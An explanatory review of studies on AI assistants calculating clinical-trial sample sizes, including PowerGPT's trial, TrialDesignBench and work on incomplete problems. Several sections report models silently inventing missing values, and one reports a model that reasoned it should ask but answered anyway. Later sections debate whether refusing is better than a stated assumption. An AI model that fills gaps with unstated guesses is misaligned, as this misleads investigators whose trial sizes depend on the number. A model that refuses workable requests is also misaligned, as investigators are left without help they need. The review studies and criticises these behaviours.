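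Lu and colleagues also tested PowerGPT in a randomised trial, which is unusual for such a tool. They assigned 36 people at two American universities, about half of them statisticians, to use either PowerGPT or traditional methods, and analysed results from 35. Participants had three hours for eight scenarios, choosing a statistical test and calculating a sample size for each. The tests ranged from comparing one average with a fixed value to survival analysis.

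PowerGPT users got 94.1% of their sample sizes right, compared with 55.4% in the comparison group. They averaged 4.0 minutes per problem, while the comparison group averaged 9.3. Non-statisticians benefited most, completing all of the sample size problems with PowerGPT but only 60% without it.

The accuracy figures exclude unfinished problems, which were much more common in the comparison group. Readers can work out the underlying counts from the published percentages.

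| | PowerGPT | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 17 | 18 |
| Sample size problems set | 136 | 144 |
| Finished | 135 | 112 |
| Correct | 127 | 62 |
| Correct, as a share of those finished | 94.1% | 55.4% |
| Correct, as a share of all those set | 93.4% | 43.1% |

The gap widens from 39 percentage points to 50 if unfinished problems are counted as failures, so not counting them that way worked against PowerGPT. The difference in the groups' experience probably did too, since only two of the 17 PowerGPT users had used other power software before, compared with eight of the 18 people in the comparison group.

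The statistical analysis is weaker. Lu and colleagues appear to have treated the 247 finished answers as independent, although they came from 35 people, and someone who struggles with one problem will probably struggle with the next. Their 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy is 27.9 to 49.6 points, and the usual correction for clustering would widen it. Even in the extreme case, where each person got everything right or everything wrong, the interval would run from about 8 to 69 points. The advantage is hard to dismiss, but its size is less certain than the published interval suggests.

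Scoring may account for part of the gap. Only one of the 11 people in the comparison group who finished the log-rank problem, a standard survival comparison, got it right. Accepted methods for survival trials give slightly different answers. For the pancreatic cancer trial, Freedman's method requires 197 deaths and Schoenfeld's requires 191. If the reference answer used Freedman's method, as PowerGPT does, and the markers required an exact match, they would have marked down a participant who used Schoenfeld's formula correctly. This would not change the overall result, because the comparison group's accuracy was only about two thirds on the six non-survival problems.

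A bigger limitation is that Lu and colleagues let the comparison group use textbooks, statistical software and Google, but no AI tools. They did this to isolate the effect of PowerGPT from that of other AI help, but it leaves open whether PowerGPT is more accurate than ordinary ChatGPT, which most participants in both groups had used before. An investigator without a statistician is quite likely to be choosing between those two. The pancreatic cancer example gives some reason to prefer the fixed function, but a third group using plain ChatGPT would have answered the question.

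Participants almost certainly had every input they needed. A sample size problem has a single correct answer only if its inputs are known, and three statisticians who co-wrote the paper agreed on the correct answer in every case. About six of the eight wrong answers in the PowerGPT group began with choosing the wrong test, so the calculations themselves were very rarely wrong.

### Recalculating the size of real trials

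Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and developing large language models using one million clinical trials*, built a sample size task from published papers on real trials, whose protocols are less tidy than textbook problems. They selected trials whose registered enrolment also appeared in the trial paper's sample size section, and used a language model to condense that section into a short list of assumptions. The models under test received this list with a description of the trial and had to calculate the number of patients.

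On the 1,000 most recent trials, GPT-4o's estimates were off by an average of 452 patients, and those of the smaller GPT-4o-mini by 411. A small open model that the researchers had trained further on trial data had the lowest average error, at 356 patients. Open models without that training had average errors of 575 to 1,770 patients.

An average error of 400 patients is larger than the entire sample of a blood-pressure trial that needs 244, but a few very large trials can dominate such an average. One answer that is wrong by 20,000 patients, in a vaccine trial for example, adds 20 to the average across 1,000 trials. The averages therefore rank the models roughly but do not show their error on a typical trial.

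Another difficulty is that the reference answer is the number of patients each trial's investigators planned to enrol. Some investigators will have worked backwards from a budget, and others will have rounded up or added a margin. A model can therefore calculate correctly from the stated assumptions and still not match that number. Wang and colleagues caution that their task reflects historical practice and does not necessarily reward the best design.

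The models also probably did not always have all the inputs. The condensed lists cover the treatment effect, significance level, power and dropout. If a paper gave the expected difference but no standard deviation, the model had to supply its own, and any resulting error counted as a mistake in calculation. This was probably common, since only about half of the trials that Charles and colleagues reviewed had reported every input. The average error therefore reflects both arithmetic and guessing, and nobody can separate the two from the published figures.

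### Newer models and absent inputs

All the models with published results on sample size calculations are old by the standards of late 2026. Sebo and Wang, Dobler and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all found that newer models generally did better than older ones, so current models probably make fewer formula and arithmetic errors. No published study seems to have tested this.

Sebo and Wang supplied complete and correct inputs in every example, so even a perfect score would not show what a model does when an input is missing. They did not draw examples from published papers, because papers often omit values needed to check the calculation. That was sensible for a test of arithmetic, but it excluded the cases that most resemble an investigator who does not know an input. An assistant could answer all 24 problems correctly and still invent a standard deviation when none was supplied.

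*TrialDesignBench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5, on a related task: choosing a statistical design for 617 early cancer trials that set out to find a suitable dose. Given the information in the registry and the protocol, the models chose the right type of design 61% of the time on average. Average accuracy rose to 81% when the researchers added facts that the documents did not state but that an experienced statistician would infer, such as how quickly patients were likely to enrol.

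Some of that gain came from how the test was constructed, because Tang and colleagues derived the reference designs from a decision tree that uses several of the same facts. But the models often inferred these facts poorly when they weren't supplied. Among trials that were testing a combination of drugs to find the right doses, for instance, the models correctly identified only 20% to 45%, depending on the model.

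Like the textbook tests, PowerGPT's evaluation did little to measure performance when inputs are unknown. The system can suggest a value for an unknown effect size, but participants had little reason to use that feature because each scenario had a single agreed answer. PowerGPT's 94.1% accuracy therefore applies to investigators who already know their inputs.

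## What AI assistants do when an input is missing

Suppose the investigator planning the blood-pressure trial asks for the sample size needed to detect a target difference of 5 mmHg with 90% power, but leaves out the standard deviation. The sample size depends on the standard deviation, so the request has no single correct answer. An assistant will still reply, and whether the investigator learns that an input was missing depends on the kind of reply it gives.

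### Five kinds of reply

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, sort replies to incomplete questions into five types. They developed the scheme for mathematics and logic problems, but it suits sample size requests well. The replies below are invented answers to the request just described.

| Type of reply | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Silent assumption | "You need 122 patients per arm." |
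| Stated assumption | "You didn't give a standard deviation, so I assumed 12 mmHg. That gives 122 patients per arm." |
| Abstention | "I can't calculate a sample size without the standard deviation." |
| Conditional answer | "Each arm needs about 0.84 times the square of the standard deviation. That is 122 patients if it is 12 mmHg, 190 if it is 15 and 273 if it is 18." |
| Asking | "What standard deviation do you expect for systolic pressure in these patients?" |

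An assistant that assumes a standard deviation of 12 mmHg gets the same 122 patients per arm whether or not it states the assumption, and the number is equally likely to be wrong. But an investigator can object that the clinic's patients vary more than that only if the assistant states what it assumed.

Abstaining avoids a wrong number but leaves the investigator no closer to a design. A conditional answer takes the calculation as far as the available information allows and shows how much the missing value matters. Asking for the value is the quickest way to get a usable answer if the investigator has it but forgot to mention it.

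Tong and colleagues assign each reply to exactly one type, which makes scoring simple, but a good reply can belong to several. For example, a statistician who received this request by email might well send the three conditional figures and ask which standard deviation is closest to the truth.

### Indirect evidence from trial design

No published study appears to have tested how AI assistants respond when a clinical sample size request omits the effect size, standard deviation or baseline rate. The evidence is therefore indirect.

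Researchers cannot reanalyse the existing accuracy tests to find out whether ChatGPT disclosed any assumptions it added to the calculations, because Sebo and Wang saved only the final sample sizes and not the models' explanations.

According to Lu and colleagues, PowerGPT either states an assumption or asks the user when the effect size is unknown. They do not explain how it chooses between the two or what makes an assumption reasonable. They list guidance backed by the literature as a future improvement, so the values PowerGPT suggests probably come from the language model itself.

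The structured request in Lu and colleagues' example has no field for where a value came from, so a guess and a sourced value would reach the R function in the same form. The final reply would distinguish them only if the model's explanation did so, and the PowerGPT trial did not report whether such explanations were given.

*TrialDesignBench*, the test of design choice in early cancer trials, addresses missing inputs more directly. Tang and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which gives rare design types as much weight as common ones. Supplying the facts that the protocols left unstated raised the models' average balanced accuracy from 0.31 to 0.53.

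One unstated fact caused more wrong answers than all the others combined. That fact was whether side effects could take so long to appear that new patients would arrive before doctors had finished assessing earlier ones. A protocol typically gives the assessment period, but somebody has to estimate how fast patients will enrol. Like a baseline rate or a standard deviation, the enrolment rate is a fact about the setting that nobody has written down.

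Tang and colleagues also gave the models a decision tree in place of the missing facts. Each model answered yes-or-no questions and gave its reasons, and a program then turned the answers into a design. Balanced accuracy rose to 0.55 with the tree alone, slightly higher than with the facts alone, and to 0.73 with both. These gains somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the tree was also the marking scheme. Regardless of the scoring, the tree also made the models state each fact they had inferred, so a statistician could find and dispute it.

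The models could not ask for more information. They had to name a design or answer yes or no, so the benchmark measures how well they infer unstated facts, not whether they would tell a user that they had inferred them. The inferences were not easy for people either. When experts rechecked 51 trials first labelled in the benchmark as tests of drug combinations, they moved 31 to the single-drug category.

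### Mathematics problems with a fact removed

Researchers have studied missing information more directly in mathematics, where they can delete one fact from a complete problem. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) produced 1,311 incomplete problems by removing either a fact needed for the solution or the question itself. They gave these to five reasoning models (models that write out long intermediate steps before they reply), including Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o3-mini.

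One of their illustrations closely resembles a sample size request. A user says a living room is 6 metres long and asks how many 60-centimetre tiles to buy. Any specific number of tiles is meaningless without the room's width.

When the models received only the problem, they asked for the missing information about 25% of the time. Adding an instruction to ask if necessary raised this to about 50%. The models asked about complete problems at most 8% of the time, even with the instruction, so they were not asking indiscriminately.

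The models sometimes identified a missing fact but did not ask for it. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Plus, show their intermediate reasoning. In about a fifth of the problems where a fact was missing and these two did not ask for it, their reasoning had identified the need to ask. The true share may be higher, because the model that Huang and colleagues used to classify long chains of reasoning read only the first ten steps. In one example, the reasoning concluded that requesting more details was the best approach and drafted the question, but the model then gave an answer anyway.

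More often, in roughly three quarters of these failures, the models' reasoning included steps to work around the missing information internally, for instance by assuming a value. When the models were not instructed to ask and did not ask, their reasoning on problems from one of the two sources was also 1.3 to 2.6 times as long as on complete problems. A long wait for an answer therefore does not show that an assistant has handled a missing input properly.

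Tong and colleagues tested a different set of models on 274 incomplete problems, which three human experts had checked. Each reply scored 0 for a silent assumption, 25 for a stated assumption, 50 for abstention, 75 for a conditional answer and 100 for asking. GPT-5 averaged 20. The other models, including DeepSeek-R1 and several large versions of Qwen and Llama, averaged between 4 and 12.

These averages imply a minimum number of silent assumptions, because every other kind of reply scores at least 25. GPT-5 must have made silent assumptions on at least about a fifth of the problems, and each of the other models on at least half. A model that guessed every time but always admitted it would have scored 25, which is higher than any of these models scored.

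One test problem shows how a guess can look like knowledge. A student answers all ten questions in a contest that adds points for correct answers and subtracts points for wrong ones, and she finishes with 29 points. The task is to work out how many she got right. The original version gave 5 points for a correct answer and took off 2 for a wrong one, but the researchers had removed those figures. In the sample response they describe, the model invented point values and returned a number.

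The models in both studies are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may ask for missing inputs more readily. Sample size requests could also be easier or harder for them than these puzzles. A missing standard deviation should be easier to spot than a gap in a logic problem, because it has a named place in a well-known formula. But a model's training text probably includes many blood-pressure trials with a standard deviation near 12 mmHg, so the model can always supply a plausible value itself. Medical benchmarks such as HealthBench and MediQ also test whether models seek missing context, but the missing facts concern a patient's condition, not the design of a trial.

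### Why models fill the gap

The most likely explanation is how developers train models to reason. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. For mathematics, developers usually reward a final answer that matches the known one. If every training problem includes all the information needed to solve it, the model can earn a reward by giving a definite answer but never by asking a question or refusing to answer.

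Tong and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on answerable problems alone lowered the score of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, on incomplete problems from 22.8 to 8.7. A score of 8.7 is possible only if at least 65% of the replies contained an unstated assumption. Over the same training, the model's accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems rose from 84% to 94%, so a developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have seen an improvement.

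The score of a larger Qwen model fell further, from 29.2 to 5.3, but the score of a Llama model similar in size to the smaller Qwen rose slightly, from 3.3 to 6.2. The difference probably arises from earlier training. Tong and colleagues had first fine-tuned both Qwen models, but not Llama, on their own synthetic data, which seems to have taught the Qwen models something about handling incomplete problems. Llama had almost none of this ability to lose. The experiment therefore shows that answer-only training can erase a recently learned tendency to acknowledge missing information. It is weaker evidence that such training creates the tendency to guess.

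The training also seems to have changed the model's default behavior more than its abilities. On a separate set of unanswerable problems, the answer-only version of Qwen3-8B scored 8.8 out of 100 under the five-type scheme. When the researchers added a line telling it to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, it declined to answer 74% of the time, about as often as before the training. Huang and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since permission to ask roughly doubled the share of replies in which a model asked.

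Another prompt, which encouraged the model to express its uncertainty in words, worked less well, and the model scored 9.6 on Tong and colleagues' main test. An assistant would probably make fewer silent assumptions if the investigator told it that some inputs may be missing and asked it to name them before calculating. But no one has measured this for sample size requests, and judging by the mathematics results, the assistant would probably still fail to mention a good share of the gaps.

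### Training models to ask or hold back

If rewarding definite answers encourages guessing, developers can change the rewards. Tong and colleagues created 120,000 incomplete problems for this purpose. For each, a language model mapped out the steps of a complete problem's solution, removed or altered a fact the solution depended on, and rewrote the problem so that it still read naturally. These incomplete problems made up about 30% of the training set, and the rest were ordinary problems with answers.

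On the incomplete problems, the reward was 1.0 for asking for the missing input, 0.6 for a conditional answer and 0.3 for abstaining. The penalty was 0.3 for a stated assumption and 1.0 for an unstated one. The researchers chose these values to express an order of preference and did not derive them from data on what helps users.

The training worked well by its own measure, at a modest cost in ordinary accuracy.

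| Model | Incomplete problems, answer-only training | Incomplete problems, new rewards | School mathematics, answer-only training | School mathematics, new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.7 | 51.7 | 93.9% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.3 | 57.2 | 94.8% | 90.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 6.2 | 53.6 | 84.2% | 81.4% |

On harder competition problems, the two Qwen models lost less than one percentage point or improved slightly. In a smaller experiment, raising the proportion of incomplete problems from 30% to 50% increased the score on those problems from 44 to 53, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90% to 82%.

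A model that refused every incomplete problem would score exactly 50, so the scores in the 50s are less impressive than they look. Tong and colleagues also tested a simpler method that rewarded only "I don't know" on such problems, which brought Qwen3-8B to 48.7. Most of that model's improvement therefore came from learning to refuse. Adding a reward for asking questions and giving conditional answers contributed three more points for Qwen3-8B and nearly eight for Qwen3-14B. Refusals appeared early in training, while questions and conditional answers became more common gradually.

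The results are also somewhat circular, because the same categories set both the rewards and the test scores. GPT-5 sorted the replies into these categories, and human experts agreed with its labels at least 95% of the time on a sample, so the labels seem sound. But the scores only show that the models learned this particular order of preference, not that people who received the replies made better decisions.

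Asking for a missing fact is useful only if the model can use the answer. In *Pause or Fabricate*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on short exchanges instead of single replies. Their method, GRIL, rewards a model for identifying that a problem is incomplete, and halves the reward for each turn the model wastes before doing so. The training program then supplies the missing fact, and the model gets another reward if it solves the problem. GRIL also penalizes asking about a complete problem, so a model cannot do well by asking every time.

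The researchers applied GRIL to four very small models. When given school problems with one numerical fact removed, a model with 1.5 billion parameters identified 4.6% of them as incomplete before training and 90.8% after. The share it went on to solve rose from 1.8% to 61.6%. For a model twice that size, a warning that information might be missing raised detection from 28% to 82%, and GRIL raised it to 88%. GRIL had a larger advantage over the warning in solving the problems afterwards, which the model did 74% of the time after GRIL and 55% with the warning.

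Qiu and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on complete problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 52% to 70%. They suggest that learning to check whether a problem is complete makes a model reason more carefully. A simpler explanation is that half of the training problems were complete, so the model had a lot of practice solving them.

Models can also learn to ask about missing facts by imitating examples instead of through rewards. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 10,800 examples in which another model had either solved a complete problem or asked about an incomplete one. The trained model asked about 78% of the problems with a missing fact, but only 57% when the training examples also contained the other model's intermediate reasoning. Longer reasoning helped the model solve complete problems but seems to have made it more likely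 to try to solve incomplete ones too.

Unlike a school problem that lacks a single number, trial planning also involves preferences and working practices that people rarely mention. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a test from 519 professional writing tasks in 25 fields, including medicine and law. They hid the recommended procedure and the document's required contents, and let a model ask up to five questions before GPT-4o wrote the document. Training that rewarded questions whose answers drew on the hidden information raised the average share of requirements the document met from 0.50 to 0.65. Training the model to imitate synthetic conversations lowered it to 0.46.

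This is probably the training study closest to a statistical adviser's work, because its tasks have no single right answer. The score rose from 0.65 to 0.83 in the social sciences, but only from 0.48 to 0.53 in technology. A trial planner has to find out which outcome matters, how the clinic measures it and what else the patients' treatment involves, and training on school mathematics may do little to improve an assistant's questions about these things.

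### Should an assistant avoid making assumptions?

Tong and colleagues reward refusing to answer more than answering with a stated assumption, so "I can't calculate a sample size" would earn a higher reward than "I assumed 12 mmHg, which gives 122 patients per arm."

This order makes sense for the contest problem because the missing points have definite values, the person who set the problem knows them, and an answer based on other values is worthless. But nobody can know the standard deviation of a trial that has not started. Even a value taken from three earlier trials is an assumption about the next one, and investigators cannot choose a sample size without making such an assumption. An assistant that refused to assume anything would leave the guess to the investigator, who may have even less information.

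Where an assumed value came from probably matters more than whether the assistant made an assumption. The same 12 mmHg might come from a published trial in similar patients, a cardiologist's judgement or the language model's own guess. An investigator can look up the trial or question the cardiologist, but the model's guess may have no source to check. Tong and colleagues' definition partly allows for this distinction, because their category covers assumptions not grounded in the problem. But their puzzles contain no earlier trials to cite, so training on them cannot teach a model to prefer a sourced value to an invented one.

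Human investigators often state an assumption and little else. *The MAR method versus the visual estimation method*, which reports a randomised study in which students estimated blood loss, is fairly open by comparison. It explains that no earlier effect size was available, so the researchers assumed a medium effect of 0.5 standard deviations. With 85% power and a 5% significance level, they needed about 60 students per group. That number fits a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in one direction only. A two-sided test would need about 72. This choice is not listed among the inputs, so readers have to work it out from the result.

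Trial protocols often omit the same detail. Among the 50 approved protocols that Jansen and colleagues examined, 20 did not specify whether the test was one-sided or two-sided, and nine omitted the standard deviation or the control group's event rate. Only half gave every input. The trials in the review of bleeding gave a source for the effect size somewhat more often. *Definition, analysis, reporting, and interpretation of perioperative bleeding in randomized controlled trials* reports that 26 of 90 calculations took their effect size from an earlier study and eight used the trial's own pilot phase.

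One can still reasonably defend penalising stated assumptions, because a label such as "I assumed 12 mmHg" protects the investigator only while it stays attached to the number. Someone may copy "122 patients per arm" into a grant application and leave the assumption in the chat. Trial documents do lose information in this way. Jansen and colleagues found that two of the 50 protocols lacked a target effect size when first submitted, but six lacked one by the time the committee approved them.

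A second argument for scoring a stated assumption slightly below a question is the effect on training. If both received the same reward, a model could get it by attaching a disclaimer to every guess, and training would give it no incentive to ask. A small penalty discourages this, so it may be a sensible training signal even if the score for an individual reply doesn't match that reply's value to an investigator.

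These arguments are a better case for penalising a bare guess than for refusing to calculate. If an assistant says that its standard deviation of 12 mmHg is a guess, that 15 mmHg would require 190 patients, and where the investigator might find a better value, it gives far more help than a refusal does. It also makes the number harder to copy without its caveats.

The best way to handle a missing input depends on which input it is. An assistant can state the usual significance level and power and proceed with them, but it should ask about the target difference and whether an expected reduction in the event rate is relative or absolute. The standard deviation and the baseline rate are harder to handle because the investigator may not be able to supply them immediately.

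### When the investigator doesn't know either

Tong and colleagues' scheme gives the highest reward for asking the user, because asking leads most directly to the missing information. This assumes the user has it. An investigator who left out the standard deviation because they had no idea what it was will answer "I don't know".

The training studies mostly don't cover cases where the user also lacks the missing information. Tong and colleagues score the model's question, but nobody answers it. In GRIL's main tests, the program always has the deleted fact and supplies it once the model has identified the gap. The professional writing tasks use a second language model as the user, which can see all the hidden information. A system that learned to ask questions under these conditions has had little practice with users who don't know the answer either.

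Qiu and colleagues ran one such test, in which the simulated user answered requests with evasive remarks such as "I don't know" or "Don't ask me." GRIL raised the success rate of the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 62.5% to 86.7%, while the 3-billion-parameter model was already at 89% and hardly changed. They interpret the improvement as the model ending the exchange gracefully instead of inventing a value. That is the right outcome for a school problem, but a clinical investigator would still have no sample size and might turn to an assistant that does invent a value.

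In its second question, an assistant would do better to ask for something the investigator can find. Few clinicians know a standard deviation offhand, but many could export last year's blood-pressure readings or name a similar trial. The assistant can calculate the standard deviation from the readings, or from the standard error and group size in the trial report. For a baseline rate, the investigator may not know what proportion of patients will have a stroke within a year, but someone could look up how many patients the clinic treated last year and how many of them had a stroke.

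If such questions fail too, a conditional answer is the most informative reply left, though it becomes less useful as the number of unknowns grows. With a target difference of 5 mmHg and a standard deviation between 9 and 15, the blood-pressure trial needs 69 to 190 patients per arm. If the target difference could also be anywhere from 4 to 6 mmHg, the required number is between 48 and 296, which accurately reflects what the investigator knows but doesn't give a funder the single number they will want.

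A conditional answer can still involve guesswork, because the assistant chooses which values to list. The invented reply at the start of this section listed standard deviations of 12, 15 and 18 mmHg. An investigator with no other information might well choose the middle value and plan for 190 patients per arm. If the assistant had listed 9, 12 and 15 instead, the same investigator would have planned for 122 per arm, or 136 fewer patients in total, even though the formula is correct in both replies. The values in the table therefore need a source as much as a single assumed value would. If the assistant has no source, the size of the trial may still depend on how well it guesses.

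## How far to trust a number the assistant supplies

When an assistant offers a standard deviation of 12 mmHg for a blood-pressure trial, the figure may come from the language model's memory, from a paper the assistant found, or from data it generated for imaginary patients. Researchers know most about the accuracy of figures recalled from memory, because they can ask a model for hundreds of quantities and check each answer against the true value.

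### Guesses from memory

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 400 questions. The questions were drawn from NHANES (a US health survey), national figures on conditions such as diabetes, a personality survey and a set of job listings. A typical question asked what percentage of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. The researchers calculated the answers from raw data and chose statistics not published in that form, so the models had to estimate them rather than recall them. A trial's baseline rate is a similar kind of quantity.

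The larger models' estimates were more accurate. The median error was 16% to 21% of the true value for Gemini 3 Pro and about 23% for Claude Opus 4.5, but around 90% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Judging by the trials that Charles and colleagues reviewed, human planners are not obviously better than the best of these models, though the two tests differ too much for a close comparison. Newer models may have improved.

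The models did worst on US health data, where their median guess was 18.0% and the median true value was 40.3%. Hobor and colleagues conclude that models assume conditions are rare when uncertain. They add that the models beat a fixed guess of 50% on 97.5% of questions where the true value was below 20%, but on only 57.8% where it was above 50%. That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because any guess below 50% beats the fixed guess when the true value is, for example, 10%.

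An error of this size in a baseline rate would make a trial much too large or much too small. Suppose the true rate is 40%, the treatment prevents one event in four, and the investigators want 80% power. They need 356 patients per arm. If they guess a rate of 18%, they will calculate that they need 1,028. If they also expect a fall of ten percentage points whatever the baseline, instead of a one-in-four reduction, they will calculate 177 per arm, and the trial will have only about a 50% chance of detecting the effect.

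A poor guess can still be useful if it comes with a realistic margin of error. Hobor and colleagues therefore asked models for a 95% interval with each estimate and measured coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true value. If an assistant gives 95% intervals for the standard deviation in 20 trials and its stated confidence is right, about 19 will contain the value the trial later reports. The models' coverage ranged from 9% to 44%, or roughly 2 to 9 intervals out of 20.

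More reasoning effort did not consistently improve accuracy or coverage, although it made the intervals somewhat wider. GPT-5.2 was a partial exception: its median error fell from 71% at the low setting to 39% at the medium one. Several models declined some questions or asked for clarification. That is often the right response, but if they skipped the harder questions, the results overstate how well they perform.

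Asking for a higher level of confidence may not help either. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested small, older models on order-of-magnitude puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the true answer 65% of the time. The requested confidence made almost no difference for GPT-4o-mini, whose intervals contained the true answer 63% of the time at 90% confidence, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. The researchers suggest that a model behaves as if it could see only part of the range of possible values and so ignores the extremes. This assumption fits the pattern, but they did not look for it inside a model.

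A guess can also be judged by how much real data it could replace. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 178 averages and proportions from NHANES and two business datasets, comparing each model's estimate with one based on a few records drawn at random from the relevant group. A model's estimate was worth about five records. On the health questions, OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than a sample of five people 74% of the time. The figure fell to 60% for samples of ten, 47% for twenty and 38% for thirty.

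No published test seems to have covered the standard deviations that models supply. If blood pressure in a clinic has a true standard deviation of 12 mmHg, an estimate from five readings could easily fall anywhere from 4 to 20 mmHg, while an estimate from thirty would usually fall between 9 and 15. An investigator who can export thirty readings from patients like those the study will enroll probably has better information than a model can recall.

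Renda and colleagues also found that a model's confidence was an unreliable guide to its accuracy, matching it reasonably well on health questions but not consistently on business ones. Their models tended to overestimate, while those in Hobor and colleagues' study guessed too low on health data, so an investigator can't correct a guess by always adjusting it in the same direction.

### Correcting overconfident intervals

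Statisticians can correct overconfident intervals with a method called conformal prediction, which uses a model's past misses to decide how much to widen its next interval. Epstein and colleagues used a simple version. Applied to an invented blood-pressure example, it works like this:

1. Collect past questions with known answers, such as the standard deviations in 19 completed blood-pressure trials. Ask the model for a 95% interval for each one, using the same wording every time.
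2. Record how far each true value lies outside its interval. If the model said 10 to 12 mmHg and the true value was 13.5, the miss is 1.5. A value inside the interval gets a negative score, equal to its distance from the nearer end.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.95 × (19 + 1), which is the 19th and largest. Suppose it is 2 mmHg.
4. Add 2 mmHg to each end of the model's interval for the new trial. An interval of 11 to 13 mmHg becomes 9 to 15.

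For the running example, the original interval implied 102 to 143 patients per arm, and the corrected one implies 69 to 190. The method works because, if the new trial is of the same kind as the other 19, its miss is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a one in twenty chance of being the largest.

Hobor and colleagues used a version that scales the correction to the width of each interval, and it brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model and dataset. They describe the correction as widening the intervals two to five times, but under their formula the corrected interval extends two to five original widths on each side of the estimate, which makes it four to ten times as wide.

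One recommendation is to use at least 15 questions with known answers for each model and subject. A 95% guarantee strictly needs 19, because with 15, even a correction based on the largest miss guarantees only about 94%. With fewer than 39, the correction depends entirely on the largest miss, so one odd question can make every later interval much wider.

The harder requirement is that the past questions resemble the new one. A correction based on adults with high blood pressure offers no guarantee for children with kidney disease or for a new version of the model. The guarantee also holds only on average, so coverage can be good for common conditions and poor for rare ones. If the 19 trial reports were in the model's training data, its errors on them will be smaller than its error on a trial that has not yet started.

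Conformal prediction is therefore less useful to a single investigator, because anyone who has the standard deviations from 19 similar trials could plan from those and ignore the model's guess. It makes more sense for a developer, who can collect such data once and use it to correct the model's intervals for many users.

### Why a second opinion adds little

If an investigator asks for a number again, or asks another chatbot, and gets a similar answer, the agreement may not mean the number is accurate. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to estimate how strongly various features predict an outcome, such as how a house's characteristics affect its price. The errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated replies, paraphrases of the question and the two models. Averaging 20 replies was no more accurate than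 using one.

The correction for patients who attend the same clinic also applies to this correlation. If the errors in k replies correlate at ρ, the replies carry as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.95, 20 replies carry as much information as 1.05 independent replies. Someone who treats the 20 as independent will make the margin of error about 4.4 times too small.

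Much of the shared error came from models reporting how each feature relates to the outcome on its own, when the question asked for its effect with the other features held fixed. When Zou and Liu removed that component from one dataset, the correlation between models fell to between 0.09 and 0.78. Guesses at a simple standard deviation might therefore be less alike. The study also didn't compare two leading models with each other. But the correlation would have to fall a long way to matter, because even at 0.5, twenty replies give less information than two independent ones.

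Models share errors on other tasks too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them, so a second model's opinion may not become more useful as models improve.

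*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model was right.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, provides some contrary evidence, using probability estimates from 15 models on 254 prediction-market questions. Two methods that learned how to combine the estimates were more accurate than any single model and than traditional pooling methods such as averaging. However, such methods can learn only from questions whose answers are known, so they have the same practical drawback as conformal prediction.

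Two chatbots may both suggest 12 mmHg because they were trained on the same few well-known trials, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right. The investigator learns more if one suggests 12 and the other 18, because at least one of them must be wrong.

### The case for model-derived priors

Some researchers in Bayesian statistics are more optimistic. In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst describes what is plausible before seeing the data as a probability distribution, called a prior, and then updates it with the data. A good prior can partly substitute for data from extra patients, so trials might be smaller if a language model could supply one.

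Arai, Selby and colleagues (2025) argue in *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* that using a language model's priors could reduce the number of patients a trial needs. They used data on side effects in 468 patients from the control arm of a prostate cancer trial. Two models, Llama 3.3 and MedGemma, suggested priors for how the number of side effects varies between hospitals, and the researchers tested how well the resulting analyses predicted side effects in patients at other hospitals. The prediction score, where higher is better, was −4.093 with Llama's prior and 80% of the training data, and −4.103 with a standard prior based on earlier research and all the training data. They concluded that Llama's prior could reduce the number of patients needed by about 66.

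The difference of 0.010 is much smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs, which was more than 0.10. Llama's prior also scored −4.094 with all the data, so adding the last 66 patients did not measurably improve its score. The standard prior might have done equally well without them, but the published results give its score only for the full data.

An earlier comparison in the same paper is no more convincing. In its table, five of the twelve settings did better than the standard prior, six did worse and one tied, yet Arai and colleagues write that every model-derived prior beat the standard one. The prompt in the best setting did not mention the disease, so knowledge of prostate cancer is unlikely to explain the gain.

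Even a clear improvement would have revealed little about how many patients a new trial needs. Arai and colleagues predicted side effects in a single arm. They did not compare two treatments or calculate power, so an investigator could not safely treat their 66 patients as a reduction in a trial's sample size.

In *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses*, Evans, Felland and colleagues (2025) used data from 28 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, to compare standard radiotherapy with a schedule of fewer, larger doses. Three chatbots reviewed the literature and proposed priors for the hazard ratio, and a radiation oncologist judged all of them sensible. The analysis gave a hazard ratio of about 2.7 with each prior, which Evans and colleagues take as a sign that the result is stable.

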